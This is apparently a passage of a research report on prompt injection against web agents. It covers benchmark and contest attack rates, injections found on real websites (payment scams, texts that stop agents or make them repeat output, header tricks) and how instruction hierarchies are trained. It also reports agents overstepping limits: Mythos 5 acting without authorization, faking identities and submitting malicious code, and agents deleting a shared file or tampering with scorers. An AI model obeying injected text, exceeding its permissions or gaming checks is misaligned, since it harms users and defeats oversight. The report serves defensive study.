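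Later figures are similarly low. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the Fable 5 system card in June, reports a 0.41% success rate for attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attackers adapted to the model and had 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with looser safeguards, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI models for safety. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described tests without the safeguards used in production. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but Anthropic says the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

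According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection by users and 97.13% robust against indirect injection. If robustness is the share of attacks that failed, about 1 in 35 indirect attacks succeeded, compared with 1 in 10,000 direct attacks. This gap is consistent with the weaknesses of agents described so far. The implied 2.87% success rate for indirect attacks is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.41%, because the two companies used different attacks and tasks.

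PromptArmor, a security company, describes its *FrontierBreach* benchmark as the only known one on which any attack succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, no attack succeeded on the other known benchmarks, which can mean that the model is robust or that the tests have become too easy. PromptArmor's result suggests that at least some of those tests were too easy, though the company has a commercial interest in making harder tests seem necessary.

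Public competitions avoid relying on companies to evaluate their own models. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, participants in the round held from 16 to 27 November sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which made a model break its rules. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These aren't rates of indirect injection, because the contest includes jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules, as well as planted text. Success depended a lot on the attacker. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever made a model break its rules, and together they did so 157,308 times.

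Newer versions have since replaced most of these models. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5, and GPT-6.2 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol. The models from early 2026 often failed without safeguards, but the best of their successors rarely fail in the companies' own tests.

### Why an attacker who adapts does better

A fixed test gives every model the same prepared texts and reports the average result. An adaptive attacker changes what failed and tries again, keeping whatever works against the particular model and product. An adaptive test therefore gets closer to the best result an attacker can find, which can't be lower than the average. Once a fixed test's texts are known, developers can train against them, and the score may then improve more than the model's actual resistance.

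In Rashidi's data, four wordings of the same request, tried on the same tasks, succeeded at rates between 25% and 75%. Each wording had 20 runs, and none of the other three differed significantly from the original, so the ranking may well be noise. But an attacker who could try all four would choose the one that worked best, so the 54% average may understate the risk.

Claude Code's Auto Mode replaces the agent's requests for permission with an automatic safety check. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test it against prompt injection, and that the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each without a successful attack. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built an attack specifically for the product, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

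These results don't contradict each other. If the 720 runs were independent, zero successes would rule out a true rate above about 0.4%, but only for attacks like those in the 72 scenarios. More repeats would not have covered other attacks. Heaton objects to how narrow the claim was and doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. Rehberger's figure is also narrow, since it reflects what one expert could do with one attack on one product. It doesn't measure the chance that a random hostile page would succeed.

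Repeated attempts can also make an attack more likely to succeed. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Opus 4.6, reported that attacks on computer use without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. Repetition did not help in a restricted coding environment, where the same model withstood all 200 attempts even without safeguards.

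Fixed tests are still useful for checking whether a new version of a model is worse, since nothing else changes between runs. A developer deciding whether to connect an email tool needs the adaptive figure, preferably for a similar product and a similar number of attempts. But Chu found that no benchmark in the survey, which runs to April 2026, tests attacks that persist from one session to another, for instance through an agent's stored memory. An agent that ignores a page's injected instructions in one session but saves them in its notes would score as safe.

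### Agents that overstep without an attacker

Before blaming a web page for a broken limit, a tester needs to know how often the agent breaks the same limit when the page is harmless. Rashidi ran GPT-4o-mini 20 times without planted text, and it never made any of the attacker's calls. That is unsurprising, because an agent is unlikely to guess a stranger's email address. But an agent told to make at most ten searches might easily make an eleventh without any planted text if the tenth didn't find what it needed.

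The closest recent measurements cover broader kinds of overstepping. Gray Swan tests agents for "reward hacking", or cheating to complete an ordinary task. This includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and ran each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one run, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

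The UK's AI Security Institute found more serious behaviour in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 tests, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Anthropic called the behaviour severe. Yet the same model had the best result to date on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, so resisting strangers' instructions is evidently a separate property from respecting the developer's limits.

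None of these figures separately measures how often agents exceed a numerical tool budget. Exceeding a budget is a milder failure than deleting a colleague's file, and it could be more or less common. A developer can easily measure it by running ordinary tasks with a stated limit of ten searches and counting the runs that reach eleven. Repeating the test with planted text in the search results would show how many more overruns an attacker causes. If the runtime already enforces the limit, the developer can count the runs with refused calls in its log.

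### What happens over many pages

A rate of 1% looks small for one page, but a research agent may read dozens. Suppose each page has a chance $p$ of making the agent do something outside its task, and the agent reads $n$ pages. The chance that none of them succeeds is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each page independently has a chance $p$ of triggering an unwanted action, set at 1% for illustration, the chance of at least one such action is 9.6% over ten pages and 33.1% over 40. On this calculation, a fetch limit reduces the risk because an agent that reads fewer pages meets fewer attacks. Rashidi's caps showed no such benefit because the agents finished before the caps applied.

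The $p$ in this formula is the share of pages that are hostile multiplied by the share of hostile pages the agent obeys. The attack success rate in a system card measures only the second factor, so $p$ is lower, because most pages contain no hostile text. If 1 page in 50 were hostile and the agent obeyed half of those, $p$ would be 1%. If the agent obeyed only 1% of hostile pages, every page it read would have to be hostile for $p$ to reach 1%.

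The formula also assumes that every page is equally dangerous, but Rashidi's finding on position suggests otherwise. In an extreme case, if the chance were 1% for the first page and halved with each page after it, the total would be about 2% whether the agent read ten pages or 40. This is probably too optimistic for a research agent. Most of the decline that Rashidi measured came from agents that stopped before they reached the hostile text, and an agent instructed to read 40 pages will reach them all. The rest may reflect a decline in obedience, but the evidence for that is seven runs at each of two positions. Hostile text from an early page also stays in the context while the agent reads later pages, so the agent may still obey it then.

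An estimate can treat the positions as independent but not equally dangerous by multiplying together the planted text's chance of failure at each one. For Rashidi's first three positions, the chance that the text works at least once is then $1 - 0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.9$, or about 71%. The text worked in at least one position on 15 of the 20 tasks, or 75%, which is quite close to the estimate. But each run contained only one planted text, so the comparison can't show what an agent does with a second hostile page after rejecting the first.

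The results for Opus 4.6 are a harder test of independence, and the formula fits them badly. Each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, so if attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt and be close to 100% long before the 200th. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Repeated attempts on a computer-use agent differ from successive pages in one run, but the likely explanation applies to both. Some situations are easy to attack and others are nearly immune, so an attempt that follows many failures is probably being made in one of the difficult ones.

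When the danger varies like this, the formula overstates the average risk and doesn't show which agents are at risk. If one of ten agents obeys 10% of the pages it reads and the other nine obey none, the average chance per page is 1%, as before. Over 40 pages, the formula gives a 33.1% chance of at least one success, but the true average is 9.9%, and the vulnerable agent's chance is 98.5%. Limiting that agent to ten pages would still leave its chance at 65.1%, so its developer would do better to disconnect the email tool.

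## What has been found on real websites

Several teams have searched the public web for prompt injections and found them on very few pages. Site owners wrote most of them, apparently as a joke or to sabotage AI systems that copy their content. Criminals also use them, mainly to obtain payments and promote fake sites. Some of the injections would make an agent that obeyed them stop early or waste time, but none of the surveys describes a page written to convince an agent that its research is incomplete.

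### How common it is

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed count. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

The researchers took phrases typical of prompt injection from earlier research and varied the wording to get 3,963 of them. They then used a program to search for these phrases in every page and its headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. The search found 27,860 matches. Many were in tutorials and news articles that merely quoted such phrases, so the researchers sorted the matches into groups, reviewed them by hand, and kept those that functioned as an instruction to an AI system. They accepted matches in headers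 without this review, because ordinary headers have no reason to contain such phrases. They kept 12,075 matches in total, or 43%.

Those texts were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, which is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. An agent that read 40 pages at random would have roughly one chance in 3,100 of encountering any of them, including the jokes. But agents read search results, which could contain these texts more or less often than a random sample. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the most popular sites, but scammers work hard to get their pages to the top of the results.

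Site operators had placed 81% of the texts themselves. Most of the rest were in job advertisements and other listings that outsiders post on a large site, and fewer than 2% came from comments. Much of the wording was copied, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all the texts the researchers collected.

It is hard to tell whether the practice is growing. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained such text. The other third gained it during the year, which suggests growth, but the sample leaves out pages that had removed the text before October 2025. Google scanned several editions of the same archive for an April 2026 report and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the counts, so this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33.

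Most text that addresses AI systems is harmless. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 edition of Common Crawl. In all, 7,959 sites sent a header meant for AI systems, and nearly all of those pointed to a resource such as a guide to the site. Only 30 sites sent an injection attempt, and 22 of those were pranks. Signals Corps, which published the survey, also checked the guides on 113,457 sites and found injection attempts in two. The company sells security software for agents, so it had no commercial reason to make injections look rare.

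### What its authors want

Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 texts that they found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. They then sorted all 15,387 texts by purpose, and gave some of them more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Texts | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI reader or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
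| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the reader's instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

The paper classes disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive. But the collection has only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 of them must have text of both kinds. Much of the "offensive" text therefore probably comes from site owners trying to spoil the output of scrapers, programs that copy web content in bulk. Text meant to reveal an AI is also mostly defensive. For example, an employer might add a line to a job advertisement to get an AI to put a telltale phrase in its application.

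Google reported a similar mix but gave no numbers. Some sites contained harmless pranks, such as instructions to change an assistant's tone. Other instructions were meant to add useful context to AI summaries, promote a business in search results, or keep AI readers away. Google also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of which it judged to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

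About 1% of the texts that Khodayari and colleagues collected contain instructions to run a harmful command (157) or reveal a secret (13). Their classification has no category for payments. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, reports a far higher share of destructive text. Of the injections detected, 14.2% were meant to destroy data and 9.5% to get past an AI moderator, while the largest group, 28.6%, was meant only to produce irrelevant output.

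Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks, and the report promotes several of the company's products. The company's monitoring data probably includes more malicious sites than a general archive does. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages the percentages are based on. It rates the severity of an attempt by the intent behind it, whether or not the attempt could work, so a single line telling an AI agent to delete its database counts as critical. The report opens with a notice to AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, so addressing an agent directly doesn't by itself show bad intent.

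### Text that stops agents or wastes their time

Three of the ten most widespread templates would affect when a run ends, and together they account for 3,466 texts, or 23% of the collection. One is an instruction for the AI reader to end with an error, which appears on 1,025 pages but only five hosts. Another, on 359 pages of a single host, is an instruction to send the user to a different site and stop. If an agent obeyed it and reported the task as done, that would be a false completion, because the user would get a referral instead of an answer.

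The third template, found on 1,018 hosts, asks the reader to repeat a fixed piece of text without end. It probably comes from a single server configuration that someone copied many times, because Khodayari and colleagues count almost exactly as many texts in one unusual header (1,022 on 1,017 hosts). At least 733 of the template's hosts must have come from Censys and Shodan, since the search of Common Crawl found injected text on only 285 hosts in total. Agents probably seldom visit such servers, because few pages link to them.

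Endless repetition would also be a poor way to prolong a run. It makes one response very long, which costs money, but that response contains no tool call, so the run would end once the response reached its maximum length, and the user would get no answer.

Google describes a website whose text directs AI readers to a second page, which streams text endlessly so that it never finishes loading. Google doesn't identify the owner. It lists the site among attempts to deter AI agents and suggests that the owner hoped to waste resources or cause timeouts.

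That page's owner only has to influence the model once, to make it open the second page. After that, the problem is in the runtime, which waits for a fetch that never ends. A cap of ten fetches wouldn't help the bridge agent, because the count wouldn't rise during the wait. The runtime would need a time limit on each fetch.

The usual motive seems to be resistance to scraping. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that crawlers and scrapers are the main targets, and see a direct conflict between people who publish content and companies that collect it automatically. Unit 42 found a personal blog with instructions for AI readers to print one word millions of times, and another site with a demand to stop scraping and commands that would delete the reader's files and crash its machine. Andrews found two sites whose headers contain strings named after Anthropic's test triggers, apparently to make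 Claude refuse to continue, and one with a warning to hacking agents to stay away. A research agent working for a single user reads the same text, though these site owners may not have meant it for such agents.

All of these texts are explicit instructions to stop, repeat something or go elsewhere. In the laboratory, Xu and colleagues prolonged runs with texts that made the work look unfinished. No survey has reported similar texts on the web, or a page aimed at a numerical limit such as a maximum of ten fetches. The closest examples are 598 trap texts on 18 hosts, which are meant to get an AI to contact a particular address or otherwise reveal itself. An agent that obeyed one might make a single extra fetch.

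### Payments and rankings

Most of the pages that do try to make agents misuse their tools were written to get money. In four of the twelve cases that Unit 42 describes, the attacker wanted the agent to make a payment: for a subscription, a donation, a pair of running shoes and a transfer of $5,000. An agent that paid would exceed its limits even if the user had given it a payment tool, because the user never approved the payment. In another case, a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" included 24 attempts to make an AI moderator approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attack of its kind.

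Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* documents two campaigns in more detail. In one, scammers disguised a page as documentation for programming software and filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with an error would find it. They claimed that fixing the error required a $3 licence, which could be bought by card or cryptocurrency. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the scam targeted people as well as agents.

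The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI readers to rank the fake site as the official one. Khodayari and colleagues found more than a hundred times as many promotional texts as texts seeking secrets, though most of the promotional ones were for ordinary products, pages or people.

Like Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler sells protection against the threat it describes. The two companies' cases also overlap. Zscaler traced the fake documentation to someone with ten code repositories, each linked to a similar site. Unit 42 had already reported one of those sites, the running-shoe site, so adding up the cases in vendors' reports would overstate the number of attackers.

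### Whether any agent obeyed

None of the reports from Google, Unit 42, Zscaler, or Khodayari and colleagues documents a case in which an agent in real use obeyed one of these pages. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed successful attack on a deployed ad-checking system. The cryptocurrency account linked to the fake licence had received payments, but they were larger than the page asked for, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams.

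The evidence that agents could obey injected instructions comes from tests. Zscaler gave an agent a payment tool with no spending limit and ran it on the licence page with 26 models. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini, all since superseded. On the fake DeBank site, two models wrongly judged the page legitimate, but none did when they could compare it with the real site. Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", which overstates them, because the agent ran in a sandbox with no real money.

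Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the texts they had found on 13 models. Each model summarised the page containing each text, with the page supplied in four different formats, which made 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected text in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the researchers had reduced the page to plain text, probably because this removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. In six runs, the model recognised the injection and followed it anyway.

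These rates are low partly because the texts are crude and the task was only to write a summary. The models had no tools, so the test can't show whether an agent would have acted on the text or stopped early because of it. The user's request also matters. Andrews tested three Claude models in Claude Code with injected headers, and none acted on the injected text by default. When the user told them to follow the site's directions, they did so in 7 of 9 runs.

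### What the surveys miss

A search for known phrases finds only text that contains them. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tell the model to replace its task, and take this as a sign that the people who write injections rarely use subtle persuasion. But most of their search phrases were instructions of that kind, so this result was almost inevitable. A page that suggests the agent should consult more sources, or falsely presents a question as settled, would probably match none of the phrases. The surveys are therefore least able to detect the attacks that would most affect how an agent judges whether it has finished. The researchers call their count a lower bound and warn that it could miss implicit or disguised text, other languages and text inside images.

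A site can also show one page to an agent and another to everyone else. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers record whether the visitor is an AI bot, and 136 of them had classed Common Crawl's crawler as one. A site that shows a hostile page to all AI bots might therefore have shown it to the crawler. A site that shows the hostile page only to a particular company's agent would have given the crawler a harmless one, and no survey based on Common Crawl's archive could detect the hostile page.

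Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login and most social media. Google has left social media for a separate study. The crawl doesn't include email or private documents either, although an attacker targeting a specific victim might well prefer them to a public page.

A survey of pages can't show what happened to the agents that read them. A user might not notice a $3 charge, and someone whose agent stopped early with an error would probably try again. A company that discovered such an incident would have little reason to publicise it. The companies that run agents have the logs, and could publish how often their agents encounter injected text and how the agents respond.

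## How instruction hierarchies treat web content

AI companies train their models to disregard orders on public websites by ranking the sources of an instruction, from the company itself down to the pages an agent fetches. This ranking is called an instruction hierarchy, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher source. The training works fairly well against orders, but it helps much less when a page contains a false statement about the research subject or how far the research has progressed.

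### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want their models to do

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks messages from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user, and tool. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the agent, and user messages from the person using it. A web page the agent fetches arrives in a tool message, so it has the lowest priority.

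OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives tool results, including web pages, "no authority by default" rather than the lowest rank. The model must treat any instruction inside them as information, and OpenAI adds that "a random web page should not be trusted at all". The company revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries of those revisions in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to these rules.

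The exception is content to which the user has delegated authority. A user who asks a coding agent to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's README file, so the file has some of the user's authority. The model should follow instructions in a tool result if they are clearly intended and low-risk, and ignore those that are clearly unrelated to the task. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise it should make its best guess and prominently say that it did.

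Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contains much the same rule but bases it on whom Claude acts for. These "principals" are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users. Anthropic wants Claude to trust them in roughly that order but calls this "not a strict hierarchy", because users have some entitlements that an operator can't remove. Web pages, search results and the reports of other AI agents that Claude directs are not principals, so Claude should treat instructions in them as "information rather than as commands". It should still take the presence of such instructions into account. For example, if a page about a bridge also contains orders to AI agents, Claude has a reason to doubt the date the page gives.

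In the introduction to the same document, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues say they generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They concede that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate, so their approach has a disadvantage when a model reads text from a stranger.

Google has published more about training models to resist injections than about ranking instructions by source. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini, and Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledges that models sometimes struggle to tell a user's instructions from commands in retrieved data. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Google DeepMind trained Gemini on realistic injections from an automated attack system so that it would ignore the planted instruction and carry out the user's request. Those injections targeted sensitive information, so the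 training may or may not help against text that only prolongs an agent's run.

All of this describes what the companies want. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company's production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a revision, it can't cover every situation, and a model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

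### The cap, the user's request and the page

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper on training, put the ranking into mathematical form. Let $B_0$ be the set of all responses the model could give, and let $C_i$ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th source, counting from the top. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

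Each source can narrow the range of responses that the sources above it allow, but can't widen it. If no response would satisfy both a source and those above it, the lower source's instructions are ignored. Taken literally, the formula treats all of a source's instructions as one block, so if a user asked for 20 pages in French and only the length conflicted with a higher source's instructions, the request for French would be ignored too. The *Model Spec* avoids this by treating each instruction separately.

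Suppose the developer of the bridge agent caps fetches at 10, the user asks for a thorough answer, and the attacker's page contains a request to read more. The agent should be as thorough as the user asks within the developer's cap. These two instructions don't conflict, because the agent can give a thorough answer with 10 pages. If the user had demanded 20 pages, the cap would still have applied.

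If the agent has already made ten fetches, the cap rules out the attacker's request for more. If it has made only four, six more would fit. By the formula, the agent should then make them, because even the lowest-ranked source counts when nothing above it conflicts. Under the *Model Spec*, the agent should not, because a web page has no authority at all.

Under both versions, the agent may not make an eleventh fetch, and the user can't lift the developer's cap. Neither version determines how many of the ten fetches are enough, because "thorough" is as vague a stop condition as "enough sources". The attacker can therefore get the agent to read more without giving it an order. For example, the attacker could mention that two bridges share the name, which a thorough researcher would look into. The agent would then be reading more to obey the user, whose instructions have real authority.

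Under OpenAI's rules, an agent's work should also have an agreed scope, covering such things as permitted tools and maximum cost. Every scope must include a time after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. An agent that can't finish within its scope should tell the user and ask for approval. These rules are sensible, but they are advisory unless the runtime enforces them.

### How OpenAI trains the ranking

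Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024, with three ranks: system, user and tool. OpenAI later added a developer rank. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace's team trained models to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones and ignore the rest, including requests for an opposite or unrelated task.

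Training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy is difficult. A model may break a developer's rule because the rule was too complicated, not because it misjudged which instruction ranks higher. Some conflicts between instructions are so subtle that a second model, used as a judge, will grade the responses wrongly. A model can also learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up, which scores well in training but makes it useless for legitimate requests that involve passwords.

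Guo and colleagues designed IH-Challenge, a set of training tasks, around these problems. The high-ranked instructions are easy to follow. For example, the model may have to answer only "yes" or "no", produce valid JSON (a standard data format), or keep a PIN secret. The training then goes as follows:

1. A language model drafts a task, which consists of a high-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short program that checks whether an answer respects the high-ranked instruction. The researchers test the program on sample answers and review the task by hand.
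2. During training, an attacker model fills the slot with a message meant to make the trained model break the instruction. It can revise the message a limited number of times after seeing how the trained model responds.
3. The trained model answers the finished task several times, and the program marks each answer.
4. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely, favours the answers that passed.

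The attacker model doesn't change, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them against a model that keeps improving. Guo and colleagues mix in ordinary tasks, such as writing and using tools, to preserve that model's other abilities. They also include harmless requests that look forbidden and count a refusal as a failure.

When the researchers left out the last kind of task, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A model that refuses more can look safer, but an agent built on it would abandon more legitimate work.

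### What the training achieved

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, and named the result GPT-5 Mini-R. Higher scores are better throughout:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own prompt injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2 (injection and rank conflicts) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
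| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Avoiding needless refusals on IH-Challenge tasks | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Share of chats preferred to those of o1, an older model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The training made the model better at prioritizing higher-ranked instructions, including on tests unlike the training tasks. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. But the model became somewhat worse to talk to. OpenAI lists the last two rows under the heading "No capability regressions", which is too generous, since the paper itself calls them slight regressions.

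There is less evidence on web content than the table suggests. Only the top two rows involve injected text in tool results, and the size of the gain differs between them. OpenAI's own test uses a fixed set of attacks meant to provoke harmful actions, such as sending malicious email. A perfect score on it doesn't show whether the model could resist stronger attacks, and the test doesn't measure whether a page can make an agent run too long or stop too soon. On CyberSecEval 2, the failure rate fell only from 12% to 9%.

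People who could adapt their attacks still sometimes defeated the trained model. The researchers offered bounties to 127 remote workers, who defeated the original model on 36.2% of the tasks they attempted and the trained model on 11.7%, despite making more attempts per task against the trained model (about 52, compared with 33). With a second model checking the answers, the figure was 7.1%. These were IH-Challenge tasks rather than web pages, so the reduction is more informative than the rates. An attacker model trained against a frozen copy of GPT-5 Mini-R also improved steadily during training.

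Developers often repeat an important instruction after the untrusted text as a reminder. Guo and colleagues found that this made the original model more robust but slightly less capable. With the trained model, the protections they tried, including this one, improved robustness little and reduced capability more, and some reduced both. Developers who carry such reminders over from an older model should therefore test whether they still help.

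Other training sets, such as Hiera-Suite (2026), concentrate on conflicts between system and user messages, which rank above web content. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* also pairs system messages with user messages. It uses a program to carry out each of two conflicting text-editing instructions, which produces one right and one wrong answer. A model that learns from these sets that the system outranks the user still has to extend that ranking to web pages by itself.

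### Putting untrusted text in tool messages

If models gave tool messages the least weight, a developer could guard against any untrusted text by presenting it as the result of a tool call. A small workshop study from 2026 tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models judged other models' answers, and the attacker controlled the answer being judged. That answer appeared in an ordinary message in some runs and inside the result of a mock tool call in others.

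The tool message didn't reliably help any model, although the researcher had expected it to help. When the task was to mark answers to school mathematics problems as correct or incorrect, it usually made the attacks more successful. On two other judging tasks, the effect was smaller and varied between models.

GPT-5.4 gave the most striking result on the mathematics task. The study searched for effective attacks 18 times under each arrangement. When the answer was in a tool message, the best quarter of searches produced texts that fooled the model at least 97% of the time. That figure fell to zero when the answer was in a user message and the system message warned the model not to trust it, but only to 86% when the answer stayed in a tool message with a similar warning.

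The study suggests a plausible explanation, which is that tool results are usually true in training, so a model may learn to trust what tool messages contain even as it learns not to follow instructions in them. A calculator gives the right sum, and the top search results are more often right than the user's memory. Many of the successful texts falsely presented the answer as already verified, a claim a model might well accept from a tool. The result also bears on stop conditions, because the judge's decision that an answer is correct resembles an agent's decision that its work is done.

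It doesn't show that the hierarchy fails for web agents in general, because the tool calls were artificial and most of the models answered without reasoning at length. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, the tool message was no longer worse than the alternatives, though the attacks still worked 27% of the time. That test reused old attacks, so an attacker who adapts would probably succeed more often. Chen and colleagues had obtained a much better result in *SecAlign* (2025), where a similar arrangement cut the success rate of a simple attack on GPT-4o-mini to 1%. But they tested only one model and didn't optimise the attack.

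Another problem is that a message's label may not determine how the model represents it. The same study cites Ye and colleagues (2026), who examined the internal states of four advanced models. When a tool message contained text in the style of a user, the models still represented it mostly as user text, with scores of 76% to 88% for "user" and below 20% for "tool". If this holds widely, a ranking by label depends partly on the style of the text, which the attacker chooses.

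### Obeying an instruction and believing a claim

An instruction hierarchy settles which orders count. It doesn't settle what is true, and the bridge agent has to take the opening year from pages that have no right to give it orders. ("Believing" a claim here means only that the model acts as if the claim were true.)

Salesforce, a business software company, describes how a competitor can end a research agent's run early by publishing false pages where a company's agents are likely to find them. If a page looks authoritative and seems to satisfy the user's requirements, the agent may accept it and stop searching. The agent is still following the user's instructions, but on the basis of a false belief, so even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly could make this mistake.

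Ordinary browsing also blurs the line between orders and information. A museum's website may direct readers to its archive for exact dates, and a research agent should probably go there. An agent that refused every suggestion on a web page could hardly use the web. But the attacker's request for more reading looks much the same. It concerns the user's question, each extra fetch is low-risk, and the user asked for thoroughness, so the request could easily pass OpenAI's test for instructions that a model may follow.

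The problem gets worse when a user delegates authority to web content. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki that someone has tampered with. The right response is to notice that the instructions would weaken security and to ask the user before acting. This relies on the instructions looking suspicious, and a request to consult five more pages can look harmless.

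One reply is that models can learn to weigh claims by their source, as careful people do. Both companies ask for this. Anthropic wants Claude to trust an established programming tool more readily than an unreliable website, and OpenAI wants developers to tell the model enough about each tool for it to judge the results. Probability theory shows what good weighing would look like. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the bridge opened in a particular year, and $r$ the event that a page gives that year:

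$$\frac{P(H \mid r)}{P(\neg H \mid r)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(r \mid H)}{P(r \mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction is how often such a page would give the year if it were right, divided by how often it would give it if it were wrong. Suppose the agent starts at 50%, and honest pages give that year 90% of the time if it is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. The fraction is then 9, and the agent's confidence should rise to 90%. An attacker who wants the agent to believe in that year will print it whether or not it is right, so on a page known to be the attacker's the fraction is 1 and confidence should stay at 50%. If one page in ten is the attacker's and the agent can't tell which, its confidence should rise to about 83%.

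Under the formula, claims about the run itself count for much less. Whoever wrote a web page normally did so before the run began and can't see what the agent has read. A statement that the research is complete would therefore be there whether or not it was true, so the fraction is 1, however reputable the site. A model could give no weight to anything on a web page about its own progress, budget or permissions. This rule is simpler than judging every site, but it wouldn't cover the remark about a second bridge with the same name, because that is a claim about bridges. The remark could be true, and if it is, the research isn't finished.

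There is some evidence that models can do this weighing. In the judging study, a warning that the answer came from an untrusted source protected GPT-5.4. Without a warning, it also did better than the smaller model. The models in Zscaler's test judged the fake DeBank site better when they could compare it with the real one.

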